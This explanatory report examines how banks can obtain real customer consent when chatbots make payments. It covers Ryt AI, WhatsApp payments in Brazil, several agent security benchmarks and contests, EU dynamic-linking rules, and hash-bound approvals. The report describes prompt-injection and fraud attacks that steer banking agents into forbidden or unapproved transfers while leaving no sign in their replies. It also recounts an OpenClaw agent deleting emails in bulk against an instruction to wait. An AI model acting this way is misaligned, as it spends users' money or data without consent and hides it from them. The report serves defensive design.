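Suppose she sends three friends RM100 each on the same day. The first two transfers need one confirmation each. The third brings the total to RM300, so she must also use her fingerprint or password. If she instead pays three shops RM200 each, she spends RM600 without needing her fingerprint or password, because no single payment is above RM250.

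The second factor mainly protects the customer from an impostor. A thief who takes her phone while the banking app is open can't supply her fingerprint, but he may not need it for payments below the threshold. The daily total limits how much he can send to people without it, but the merchant rule alone doesn't limit the number of small purchases. The bank's other transaction limits may eventually stop him.

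The threshold does much less to prevent misunderstandings. A customer who hasn't noticed that the summary names the wrong Sam will probably still provide her fingerprint. At best, the extra step might make her look again. Chat is also most convenient for small payments, so many of them will rely on a single press of a button.

### How well does Ryt AI's confirmation work?

Chua and colleagues (2025) report more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. They found hallucinations, meaning false or invented output, in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the production logs. Most occurred in answers to general questions about the bank, where the software sometimes lacked the information it needed. They write that hallucinations are rare in payments and do not affect execution, because the software checks the fields, the guardrails screen the messages and the customer has to confirm.

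The bank also limits the hallucinations it will tolerate to 0.5% in transfers and bill payments and 2% in harmless contexts such as general questions. These are targets rather than measured rates. If every transaction counts as one case, a rate of 0.5% would mean 400 payment hallucinations a month at the 2025 volume. The bank would then rely on its other safeguards, including its customers' attention, to catch all of them.

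A low hallucination rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure consent very well. If a customer has two contacts called Sam and the software pays the wrong one, it hasn't invented a payee or an account number, and the payment passes every check on the fields. The bank's reviewers may or may not have counted this as a hallucination, and they could hardly have spotted the mistake in the logs unless the customer complained.

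To judge the confirmation step, one would need to know how many summaries contained a wrong payee or amount, and how many of those the customers approved. Chua and colleagues give neither number. Imagine that 1% of 80,000 summaries were wrong, which would be 800 a month. If customers caught nine out of ten, 80 wrong payments would go out. If they caught only half, it would be 400. The published figures are compatible with either result. The number of times customers pressed Decline or Edit would be a useful clue, although people also change their minds about payments that the software understood perfectly. (By the designers' account, the software discards the extracted fields and the customer's decisions when a session ends, which would make such counts harder to produce later.)

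Chua and colleagues also tested the software on 2,000 conversations that a language model drafted and experts corrected. Some had as many as ten earlier turns. In one sample, the customer asks to transfer RM1000 to John and gives his bank and account number, and the software has to put each detail in the right field. This is a sensible test of whether the software can read a request, but it doesn't include a customer who might overlook an error in the summary.

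The test compared ILMU with four models from OpenAI and Google on accuracy, speed, cost, risk and language. Compliance experts rated the risk, and people rated the language. Chua and colleagues present the results on a common scale from 0 to 1, so readers can see which model did better but not how often any of them got a payee wrong.

RinggitPlus' *Ryt Bank Hits 1.2 Million Customers As Malaysians Turn To AI-Led Banking* reported that nearly half of the bank's customers were using Ryt AI for transfers and bill payments. That would be almost 600,000 people, more than ten times as many as in the 2025 paper. By August 2026 the bank had 1.5 million customers, who had used Ryt AI more than 10 million times in its first year, according to The Star. That count covers everyday banking in general, not only payments.

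In a statement quoted in The Star's *Ryt Bank tops 1.2mil users in just over seven months* (2026), Ryt Bank said that people who use Ryt AI return to the app at nearly twice the rate of those who don't. They may simply be the customers who use their bank account most. Even if the chatbot does bring them back, this is evidence of convenience, and a customer can enjoy a quick payment without reading the summary.

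Ryt Bank's terms leave much of the checking to the customer. Under the *Ryt AI Terms and Conditions* (2025), the bank does not review or verify the software's output, and the customer is responsible for evaluating its accuracy. The DuitNow terms likewise make her responsible for checking that the displayed name belongs to the person she means to pay. It is fair to ask a customer to read a payee's name, but it would be less fair to expect her to notice that the software had chosen the wrong one of her own accounts if the summary, like the one in the advertisement, doesn't show which account was used.

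A broader rule in Ryt Bank's *Terms of Use* (2025) treats any transaction made with the customer's login details as authorised by her alone. The bank is inferring consent from a password, which is as weak a step as inferring it from a private key, as Bhuiyan and colleagues did for BONIK. The Approve button gives the bank much better evidence than either, provided the bank can show what the customer saw above the button.

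### Paying inside WhatsApp

A bank that runs the chat in its own app can design the summary and the buttons itself, and it knows that the customer has logged in. In Brazil, several companies have instead put their assistants in WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. Their early services differed in where the customer completed a payment:

| Service | Where the payment was completed | Limit at that stage |
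|---|---|---|
| Itaú Unibanco | In the WhatsApp chat | R$200 a day |
| Nubank | In the WhatsApp chat, after activation in the bank's app | R$200 per transfer and R$2,000 a day, or the customer's own Pix limit if lower |
| PicPay | In PicPay's app, with a biometric check | None stated |

Itaú Unibanco promoted its service by saying that customers could start and finish a payment in the chat without opening the bank's app. Nubank, which tested its service with 2 million customers from October 2024, made the same point. Neither bank's announcement describes a confirmation step, so it is unclear what customers saw before their money was sent or what they had to do to approve the payment. The services may well have such a step, since a launch announcement is written to attract customers and might leave it out.

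Both banks limited the amounts. Someone with a customer's unlocked phone could send at most R$200 a day through Itaú's early service. With Nubank, they could make ten transfers of R$200 before reaching the daily limit. Nubank said it also applied the same risk analyses in WhatsApp as in its own app. These measures reduce the damage from a payment the customer didn't agree to, but they don't show whether she agreed.

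At first, customers of PicPay, a Brazilian digital bank, sent requests to an assistant in WhatsApp, but PicPay processed the transactions in its own app with biometric authentication, according to PYMNTS's *Brazil’s PicPay Begins Offering Instant Payments via Meta and Microsoft*. The assistant could find a Pix key, which identifies a bank account, in a voice message or a photo. It could also find one in a restaurant's price list and then work out each person's share of the bill.

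Moving from WhatsApp to PicPay's app takes a few more seconds, but the fingerprint or face scan is good evidence that the customer is present, which an open WhatsApp chat is not. PicPay can also show the payee and the amount on its own screen, which may be the first time a customer splitting a restaurant bill sees her share. Whether the move amounts to consent depends on what that screen shows. If it only asks for a fingerprint, PicPay has authenticated the customer again without showing her what she is paying.

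PicPay may since have dropped this requirement. Bloomberg Law's *WhatsApp, Generative AI Propel Brazil Into the Future of Finance* (2025) lists it with Itaú and Nubank among the first firms to let customers transfer money directly in WhatsApp, without opening a payment app. By 2026, more than 10 million people were making Pix payments through WhatsApp with PicPay, according to PYMNTS's *PicPay Revenues Jump 85% as Financial Services Portfolio Expands*. That is far more people than use Ryt AI, but like Ryt Bank's customer numbers, the figure measures adoption and not how many of the payments people intended.

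PicPay has been more cautious with an outside assistant than with its own. The Paypers' *PicPay launches a consultation feature via ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets customers ask ChatGPT about their balances, cards, past transactions, investments and unpaid bills after they confirm their identity in PicPay's app. Only PicPay's own assistant can make payments by chat.

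## Can the chatbot be relied on to ask first and refuse the wrong request?

A bank has two ways to require a customer's approval before a language model makes a payment. It can instruct the model to list the payment details, obtain a clear "yes", and only then use the transfer tool. Or it can enforce the rule in fixed code, so that the transfer tool does not run until the customer's approval arrives. The customer sees no difference when everything works. But if the model skips the question, the money is sent under the first method, whereas the fixed code holds the payment until the customer approves it.

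Tests on simulated systems suggest that a written instruction alone is not enough to make a chatbot ask first and refuse the wrong request. The strongest models of 2026 resist most attempts to misuse them, but attackers in a public contest successfully attacked all 13 of the older models they were given. Four somewhat weaker models, playing the part of a bank's agent, safely handled only half to two-thirds of fraud attempts.

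### Telling the model to ask

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer service agents in ten settings, including a bank. A second model played the customers, who might be anxious, annoyed or in a hurry. The bank's agent had nine tools that change records, including tools for transferring money, adding a payee and freezing a card. Its policy required it to list the exact details and obtain explicit confirmation ("a clear 'yes'") before using any of these tools.

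This is a sensible rule, and it covers more than payments. But the policy's description of the transfer tool doesn't mention the customer's answer. The tool requires a client, a source account, a payee, an amount and a payment method. Its conditions concern ownership, limits and the balance, so a model can meet them all without asking the customer.

The payment tool pays only verified payees, but the model can mark a payee as verified with another of the nine tools by supplying the client's and the payee's identifiers. The model could therefore add a payee, mark it as verified and send it money, and only the written rule requires it to stop and ask at each step.

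Singh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each of 50 bank tasks. The best, Kimi-K2.7-Code, completed 52% of the tasks on all three attempts, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 28% for GLM-5.3. A model succeeded only if it left the bank's records in the correct final state without driving the customer away, so these scores do not measure how often a model moved money without the customer's "yes". The scores also depend on which model plays the customer. The best average across the ten settings rose from 32.2% to 66.5% when a different model took that role.

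The types of error are more relevant to consent than the scores are. Singh and colleagues used a language model to classify the faults in failed conversations. In the banking setting, 17.2% of faults were tool calls with wrong values, a higher share than in any other setting. Such errors make a confirmation less reliable when the model handles it itself, because the model writes the question and then fills in the tool call as a separate step. It can ask the customer whether to send 200 to her colleague Sam, receive a "yes", and then enter her landlord's account.

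Models also broke the policies they had been given. In some telecom conversations, the rate of violations reached about 91% even among the stronger models. The telecom policy has a similar confirmation rule among many others, so this is not the rate of unconfirmed changes. Training seems to help. Small models that Singh and colleagues trained on successful conversations generally broke the rules less often, including in settings they had not been trained on. But a model that usually asks first will still sometimes make a payment without asking.

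### An agent that lost its instruction

A well-known case from outside banking shows how a written rule can fail. In a series of posts on X in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described telling an agent to confirm before acting, only for it to start deleting her email. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with this case, citing an article in Fast Company.

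Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the posts. Yue had been using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer, to sort a small test inbox, and it had worked well for weeks. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut it down.

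Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost in the shortened version. She wasn't certain this was the whole explanation, since she had also been removing instructions that told the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one.

The story grew as people repeated it. Windows Central wrote of hundreds of deleted emails, but by March a speaker at a technology conference was saying that the agent had deleted the entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Whatever the number, Yue had given a clear instruction, the agent had followed it for weeks, and nothing else prevented it from deleting her messages once the instruction was gone.

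A bank's chatbot would be less likely to fail in exactly this way, because a bank would normally put its rule in the standing instructions that accompany every message, as Singh and colleagues did, whereas Yue typed hers into the conversation. Even so, Yan is right that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily "an enforced authorization boundary". OpenClaw's remedy has the same weakness because it is another written instruction. OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved to its memory a hard rule requiring it to show her its plan and get approval in future.

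### FraudBench: when the agent has to refuse

Asking first does not help if the person who answers is a thief, or if a fraudster has already talked the customer into the payment. The agent must then refuse or pass the case to staff. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether models do this in a simulated bank with 125 fictional customers and 698 internal policy documents. The agent had 17 tools, which let it check a caller's identity, change contact details, unfreeze a card or transfer money.

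Another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, played the caller. For each task it received a goal, the facts the caller knew and a way of applying pressure, and it could get a customer's protected details only if the agent revealed them. Pai and Xian avoided models such as Claude Fable 5 for this role because those models often refuse to play a fraudster, which would have made the agents look safer than they were.

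Pai and Xian wrote 150 tasks by hand and used 107 of them in the published runs. These included nine tasks for each of ten kinds of fraud, and 17 longer, multi-step attacks. To pass a task, the agent had to meet every requirement on that task's list. It might have to keep a customer's data private, recognise the sign of fraud, and give the correct reason when handing the case to a person. A failure therefore doesn't always mean that money left an account.

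The table gives the number of attacks that each model handled safely, for the categories that bear most on consent.

| Attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised push payment scam | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Account takeover | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Prompt injection | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
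| Money mule | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Attack in several steps | 9 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| All 107 tasks | 64.5% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 49.5% |

In the authorised push payment scams, the caller is the real customer, so neither an identity check nor a confirmation screen is likely to stop the payment. The agent can protect her only by detecting the deception, and no model handled more than five of the nine cases safely. Where the law makes banks reimburse scam victims, banks also have a financial reason to want agents to do better.

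Money mules were the hardest category for every model. A money mule lets other people move the proceeds of crime through her account. She may agree to every transfer, but even a perfect record of her consent would not make them acceptable.

Account takeover is closer to the problem of missing consent, because the caller uses stolen information to gain control of someone else's account. The models differed widely in how many takeovers they stopped. Nemotron-3 Ultra had the second-best overall score but stopped only three of nine, fewer than either of the models ranked below it. A bank that chose a model by its overall score could easily miss this weakness.

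The models did better on the prompt injection tasks, but each failed one to three of the nine. A single task changes a model's score by 11 percentage points, so passing eight tasks rather than six is only weak evidence that a model is better.

The multi-step attacks depend on what the caller has already said. In one kind, the caller admits that the money is other people's payroll and later asks to move it between two accounts with the same owner. That request would look ordinary without the earlier admission. The two weaker models handled only four of the 17 attacks safely.

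All of these scores come from runs where the software's search was set up to give the agent the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the policy itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Pai and Xian attribute the fall to poor searching. That is plausible, but they had matched only 21 of the 107 tasks to specific documents, and they ran each task once. Some of the fall may be due to chance or to the additional search tools. The lower figure is probably still the better guide to a real bank, where nobody would pick out the right document before each call.

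Testing each task only once weakens the whole comparison, because a model that resists a caller once may give in the next time. GPT-5.4 Nano also graded the conversations, and no fixed code checked which tools the agent had used or what had changed in the accounts. Pai and Xian warn that this kind of grader can mark a conversation as safe when the agent did something unsafe, so the true scores could be lower.

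The published runs also included no honest customers, so an agent that treated every caller as a suspect could do well on many of these tasks and still be useless to the bank. Pai and Xian call the current results preliminary and plan to add matching legitimate requests, repeated trials and checks by fixed code.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026, and stronger models seem to resist manipulation better. In the customer service tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 1.3% of the time when the user gave the harmful instruction and 2.9% of the time when it was hidden in material the agent read. These figures aren't directly comparable with the FraudBench scores, because the tasks were different and Pai and Xian also failed agents for mistakes such as giving the wrong reason.

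However, a model's capability alone doesn't reliably indicate how well it resists attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. Some scenarios involved finance, but none of the results are specific to banks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the more capable models. Across all 13 models, capability and resistance to attack were only weakly related.

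These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, eight attempts would give roughly even odds. Real attackers would usually do worse than the contestants, who could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but a bank with a million customers gives attackers many conversations to try.

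To succeed in the contest, an attack generally had to leave no clue in the agent's final reply, and 8,648 attempts met the organisers' conditions. A customer whose chatbot had paid the wrong account could therefore receive a normal message saying that it had paid her bill, so she can't rely on the chatbot to tell her what happened.

Screening the customer's messages doesn't remove the danger either. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports that Gemini's safety filtering blocked an attack when it came directly from the user, but not when the same content reached the agent through tool descriptions and other material it reads. For a banking chatbot, that material could include an invoice or a note someone else attached to a payment.

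### Checking payments outside the model

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared the two methods. In a public contest that year, people competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk a payment agent into sending money to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, including some of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In half of the planned runs, any transfer the model requested went straight to a simulated bank. In the other half, fixed code first checked the request against a set of rules, including a list of permitted recipients.

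At the three levels of the contest that allowed some recipients and not others, models working alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs, or about 0.18%. With the code check in place, there were none in 69,297 runs. The check examined 25,640 transfer requests and refused only 187 of them, and it still let 25,370 payments through.

The low failure rate for the models alone is encouraging, but it may understate the risk. Two of the 790 contest sessions behind these runs produced half of the forbidden transfers, so a few skilled attackers mattered far more than the average one. The attackers also wrote their messages for the original contest and could not adapt them to each new model.

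The zero is less surprising, because code that compares a recipient with a list will reject anyone who is not on it, provided somebody has set up the list correctly. Uchibeke, whose company developed the check, makes a similar qualification. The result is useful because it held for all 14 models, whereas a bank that relies on a model's judgement must retest it whenever the model changes.

The check did not establish consent, though. At one level of the contest, 809 of the 1,293 attack messages led all 14 models to pay the approved recipient. The contest's rules permitted such payments, so Uchibeke did not count them as failures. A bank customer who had not asked for the payment might count it as one. If both Sams are on her list of payees, a check of this kind will let the chatbot pay either one.

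To protect her consent, the code has to require her approval as well as a permitted payee. The model would propose the structured instruction, and the bank's software would hold it, show it to her and wait for her answer. That answer must reach the software without passing through the model. If the transfer tool instead had a "customer confirmed" field that the model filled in, the code would require "true" in that field, but the model could write "true" without asking her or treat an impatient "just get on with it" as a yes. The check would therefore not ensure that she had approved the transfer. Ryt AI's separate confirmation stage, with its Approve button, is closer to what is needed.

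### Identity, permission and consent

A bank needs several checks because, as Pai and Xian put it, "authentication is not authorization." A caller can prove who she is, or seem to prove it with stolen details, and still ask for something the bank should not do. Whether the customer has consented is a third, separate question.

People writing instructions for a model can easily confuse checking a caller's identity with getting the caller's consent. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested voice agents in a simulated bank call centre, an IT help desk and a delivery company. Their instructions for the bank's agent include an example in which a caller asks to move $100 from a checking account to a savings account. The agent asks for the caller's phone number and the answer to a security question, then makes the transfer without reading the details back. This may do little harm when the money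 moves between a customer's own accounts, but the model learns from the example that a successful identity check is enough.

In the same tests, moving a check out of the model made the agents more secure. Li and colleagues had an automated attacker call each of seven agents, making 50 attempts for each type of attack. When the agents could read the customer database directly, the attacker got past the identity check in 9.2% to 18.0% of attempts and obtained private information in 13.6% to 27.8%, depending on the model. When the agents could not see the customer's records and could only send queries to the database and receive limited answers, both rates fell to zero for all seven models.

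A confirmation button on transfers does not protect balance queries. The safest design gives the model only the data that the authenticated customer has asked for, so a persuasive caller can extract less.

Restricting the database did not stop the other attacks. Callers still persuaded the agents to exceed their authority in 3.2% to 14.8% of attempts, which in a bank could mean getting around a daily transfer limit. They also succeeded in 7.2% to 15.2% of attempts to plant false instructions or records, for instance by inserting an unauthorised transaction earlier in the conversation that the agent later treated as a valid request. For five of the seven models, this second rate was higher than with direct access. Li and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their main results combine the three settings, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a bank's chatbot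 in late 2026. Human callers got past the identity check more often than synthetic voices did.

Fixed code could prevent many of these remaining failures. It can check a daily transfer limit by comparing two numbers, and persuasion can't change the result. It could also decide several FraudBench tasks in which the answer depends on a single precise rule. In one, the caller wants a cash machine limit $10 above the maximum, and in another, the destination account belongs to somebody else. A bank has no good reason to leave such decisions to a model that might misread the policy or fail to find it.

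In cases involving scams and money mules, no simple rule about the amount or the payee will identify every customer whom a fraudster has deceived, and a consent check will record the customer's approval and let the payment proceed. The useful evidence may be something the customer said earlier in the conversation. A model can look for such signs and hold the payment or call in a member of staff, and if it misses one, the bank is no worse off than if it had not looked. The model should be able to stop a payment but not supply the customer's approval.

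## What must an approval be tied to?

Even if a bank waits for the customer to press Approve, it can still send a payment she didn't approve. Suppose she approves a payment of 200 to Sam, and the chatbot then asks the bank to send 2,000. If the bank recorded only that she pressed the button, it will send the larger amount, whereas a record of what she approved would let its software compare the amounts and refuse. For many online payments, EU law already requires the approval to be tied to details of the payment, but it doesn't cover every detail a chatbot can get wrong.

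### The European rule

For most online payments, EU law requires strong customer authentication, which means the customer must prove who she is in at least two independent ways, such as with a password and her phone, or her phone and her fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, which the bank checks before it makes the payment.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets the technical standards. Its Article 5 requires dynamic linking. The article belongs to the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* and makes four demands:

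- The bank makes the customer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to the amount and the payee she agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

Britain's standard, which the FCA publishes, has the same four requirements. In the example, the customer's code is valid for a payment of 200 to Sam's account. When the amount changes to 2,000, the code stops working, and the bank must show her the new amount before she can approve it.

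Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the amount, the payee and "the information displayed to the payer" from tampering at every stage of the authentication. If a language model writes the confirmation message, it could show "200" above a button that approves 2,000, either by mistake or because an attacker had manipulated the model. The bank could then hardly claim that it had protected what the customer saw.

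Banks have considerable freedom in how they make the link. Some security devices let customers type only digits, and someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, whether a code could leave out the letters in an account number. The EBA's answer, *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, allows the code to contain part of the number or none of it, as long as the bank meets the four demands. In another answer, the EBA says the bank doesn't have to compute the code on the customer's device.

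A bank could send the customer six random digits and record on its server that they are valid only for a payment of 200 to Sam's account. This works if the server checks the record properly. But if the customer later disputes the payment, the bank's own record is the only evidence that the digits were tied to it.

The rule also doesn't cover some parts of the structured instruction, such as the source account. If the software switched from the customer's spending account to her savings account after she approved the payment, Article 5 would not require the code to fail, because the amount and payee would be the same.

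The rule for batches of payments has a similar gap. One code can approve several payments if it is tied to their total and to every payee, and the EBA adds that changing, adding or removing any payee's account must invalidate the code. Say a customer approves 200 for Sam and 50 for Jane, and the software then swaps the two amounts. The total is still 250 and the payees haven't changed, so a code tied only to the total and the payees would still be valid.

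The rule applies only where the bank uses strong authentication, and the regulation has exemptions from strong authentication for low-value payments, recurring payments, transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments to trusted payees, among others. Customers are likely to make many of these payments by chat. If the customer had put her landlord on a list of trusted payees, the mistaken payment to him might not have needed a code. The bank would still have needed her consent, but it wouldn't have had to obtain it through a linked approval.

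The EU plans to replace much of the current law with the Payment Services Regulation, which keeps dynamic linking. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires banks to link the authentication of a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. The same duty applies when the customer pays through a payment initiation service, a company that starts payments from her bank account. An outside assistant that moves money in the EU might have to use such a service or become one.

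The details could still change, because the EBA has a year after the regulation enters into force to draft new technical standards, including new exemptions. The Council approved its position by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026), and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

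None of this links the customer's approval to particular data when she asks about her account. If she lets another company read her account information, the compromise text requires her bank to strongly authenticate her the first time. That authentication covers every question she asks for the next 180 days, after which the company must strongly authenticate her again when she next uses it.

### Building an approval for one payment

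A bank can go further than Article 5 and tie the approval to every field that affects the payment. Take "send 200 to Sam" again, and assume that the software has now found the right Sam, a colleague called Sam Okoro whose account ends in 4410. The approval then takes six steps:

1. **Fix the instruction.** The chatbot proposes the payment, and the bank's software stores the structured instruction in a standard format. The format has to be exact, because "200" and "200.00" would give different results in step 3.
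2. **Limit its life.** The software adds a one-time number and an expiry time, perhaps five minutes away.
3. **Compute a hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one.
4. **Show the fields.** The customer sees the payment on a trusted display, a screen that fixed code draws from the stored instruction and that the chatbot cannot write to.
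5. **Sign the hash.** If she agrees, she uses her fingerprint, and her phone signs the hash with her private key.
6. **Check and pay.** The bank checks the signature with her public key and makes sure that the approval has neither expired nor been used. It then executes the instruction it stored in step 1.

Steps 3 and 5 can be written as two formulas:

hash = H(source account, payee name, payee account, amount, currency, reference, one-time number, expiry)

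approval = the hash, signed with the customer's private key

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which many systems already use. The design works only if nobody can find two different instructions with the same hash. It also requires the customer to sign after the software has turned her chat message into a payment, so that she signs the payment itself. In BONIK, the customer signed her message before that step.

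Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system along these lines called ASU (Agent Step-Up). It runs on a separate computer, between an AI agent and whatever the agent would change, and it covers emails and file deletions as well as payments. The cryptography and the basic idea already existed. Microsoft, for example, had published a design that binds an approval to one action and does not count a language model's output as a human approval.

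In ASU, the agent receives only a reference number for the pending action. The details and the signature pass between the system and the customer's phone without going through the agent. Once the customer approves, the agent sends back the reference number, and the system executes the instruction it stored. The agent doesn't need to repeat the amount, so it has one less opportunity to change it.

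Now suppose that the customer has approved 200 to Sam Okoro and something goes wrong afterwards. In a bank that follows the six steps and recomputes the hash just before paying, each of these changes would fail:

| Change after she approves | Why the bank refuses |
|---|---|
| The chatbot asks for 2,000 and gives the same reference number | The new fields produce a different hash from the one she signed |
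| Somebody changes the stored amount to 2,000 | The stored fields no longer match the signed hash |
| Somebody changes both the stored amount and the stored hash | Her signature doesn't fit the new hash, and making a new signature requires her private key |
| The chatbot submits the approved 200 a second time | The bank has already used the one-time number |
| The chatbot submits it the next morning | The approval has expired |

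The one-time number also lets the bank catch accidental repeats. If the connection drops after the bank has paid Sam, the chatbot may not receive confirmation and may try again. The bank can then reply that the payment has already gone through. If the customer does want to send Sam another 200, she approves a new instruction with a new number, and therefore a new hash.

To prevent an approval from being used twice, the bank must mark it as used in the same operation that starts the payment. Otherwise, if two copies of the approval arrived together, the bank could accept both before marking either.

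The hash doesn't help if the amount changes to 2,000 before the customer approves. The bank would store 2,000, compute the hash from it and show her 2,000. If she approved it, her signature would be valid and the payment would go through. The only safeguard then is the amount on the screen, which she may not read.

### What you see is what you sign

The customer can't check the hash herself because it looks like a string of random characters, so she has to rely on the screen to show the payment it represents. Security engineers call the requirement that the two match "what you see is what you sign". According to Kodathala and colleagues, it fails whenever a party that benefits from a mismatch controls the display, and the usual remedy is for trusted code to show the signer the details directly.

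A trusted display for confirmations must be outside the chatbot's control, because the chatbot normally writes everything the customer reads in a chat. The bank can place the display inside the chat window, provided that fixed code draws it and the chatbot cannot change or cover it.

Kodathala and colleagues also require that two different instructions never produce the same screen. "Send 200 to Sam?" breaks this rule if the customer has two payees named Sam. "Send £200.00 to Sam Okoro, account ending 4410, from your spending account" is much less likely to break it, but if two accounts in the same name ended in the same four digits, the screen would have to show more of the number.

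The only text ASU lets the agent put on the screen is an explanation of what the agent is doing. ASU labels this text as untrusted and hides it until the customer opens it. For a simple transfer, a bank could probably leave the explanation out, because a line like "This pays Sam back for lunch" gives the customer a reason to approve before she has read whose account the money is going to.

#### Why a passkey doesn't show the payment

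Many customers already have a passkey, which can sign the hash. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The customer's device holds the private key, and the bank or website holds the matching public key. To log her in, the website sends a value called a challenge. She unlocks the passkey, usually with a fingerprint or face scan, and the device signs the challenge together with the address of the website that requested the signature.

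In an ordinary login, the challenge is a random number, so the device has no reason to show it to the customer. A bank can instead use a value computed from the payment's hash, and a standard passkey signature will then cover the payment. But the device still won't display the challenge, and it couldn't work out the payee or the amount from it, because nobody can turn a hash back into the data it came from.

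The page or app that requests the signature therefore determines what the customer sees. If the page shows 200 but passes on the hash for 2,000, the device will produce a valid signature for 2,000. A passkey signature is good evidence that somebody unlocked her device and signed that hash, but it is not evidence of what was on the screen.

One useful restriction is that each passkey works only for the site that registered it, so an outside assistant can't use its own web page to get a signature from the customer's bank passkey. It would have to send her to the bank's page or app to approve the payment, much as PicPay's assistant first moved customers from WhatsApp to PicPay's own app.

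The passkey must also be somewhere the chatbot can't use it. A bank's own assistant normally runs on the bank's servers, so it can't use a passkey on the customer's phone. An agent like OpenClaw runs on the customer's computer, and if her passkey is on the same computer, the agent may be able to interfere with the approval. Kodathala and colleagues therefore judge an approval's independence by what the agent can access, not by whether the approval involves a password, a device or a fingerprint. They think a separate phone is worth the trouble when an attacker might control the agent's computer, or when the customer may later have to prove the approval to someone else.

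### What the design guarantees, and on what assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues start from a strict definition. They assume that an attacker controls the agent completely, along with every tool, message and screen the agent can use and the computer it runs on. An approval fails their definition if this attacker can do any of the following:

- read or reconstruct a valid approval
- forge one without the customer
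- answer the approval request in her place
- alter what she sees, other than by proposing a different action
- use her approval for another action
- use it twice

An approval must leave only a negligible chance that the chatbot takes an action the customer hasn't agreed to. The customer can agree to the action itself or to a set of limits that it falls within.

They then proved that a mathematical model of ASU has the main properties a bank would want. They used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, and the proofs hold for any number of sessions. Three assumptions do much of the work:

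- **Reading:** the customer decides from the trusted fields and ignores the agent's explanation.
- **Enrolment:** only the owner of the device can register the first passkey for an account.
- **Honest display:** the page that asks for the signature shows the action that matches the hash.

The properties don't all need the same assumptions:

| Proved property | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| One approval leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
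| If an action runs, the customer's device signed its hash | Enrolment |
| An outsider with only her public key can confirm what her device signed | Enrolment |
| If an action runs, the customer approved that action | All three |

Only the last row concerns consent. When Kodathala and colleagues removed any one of the three assumptions, Tamarin found a way for an action to run without the customer's approval.

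The enrolment assumption requires a bank to be careful when a customer sets up a new phone. If a thief persuades the bank to register his phone as the customer's, his signatures will be valid, and the trusted display will show the transaction details to him instead of the customer.

Assuming that the screen showed what the phone signed is a problem in a dispute between a customer and her bank, because the bank controls what the screen shows. An ombudsman can tell from her signature that her phone signed a hash for a payment of 2,000. If she insists that the screen showed 200, the ombudsman would need other evidence to settle the matter, such as a record of the screen or of the code that drew it.

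The proofs also depend on the customer's phone and ASU's own computer being secure. They don't cover malware that controls her phone's screen, or a person who knowingly approves a harmful payment that the screen describes accurately. They apply to a model of the protocol, so a bank could still make a mistake in its own code.

In simulated tests, tying the approval to the action and drawing the screen with trusted code stopped most of the manipulation that looser approvals let through. The approvers were language models and simple programs that imitated people, so the results don't show how often a real customer would notice a problem.

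### What each approval proves

A bank that has to show that a customer agreed to a payment could be relying on any of several kinds of evidence:

| Approval | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A typed "yes" in the chat | Somebody with access to the chat answered yes | Who answered, and which payment the answer was about |
| A one-time code with no link to a payment | Somebody had the code that the bank sent | Which payment the code was for |
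| A signature given after reading a description that the chatbot wrote | The customer's device signed this payment | Whether the description matched the payment |
| A signature given on a trusted display | The customer's device signed this payment and, if the display was honest, she was shown its details | Whether she read them, and whether a fraudster had deceived her |

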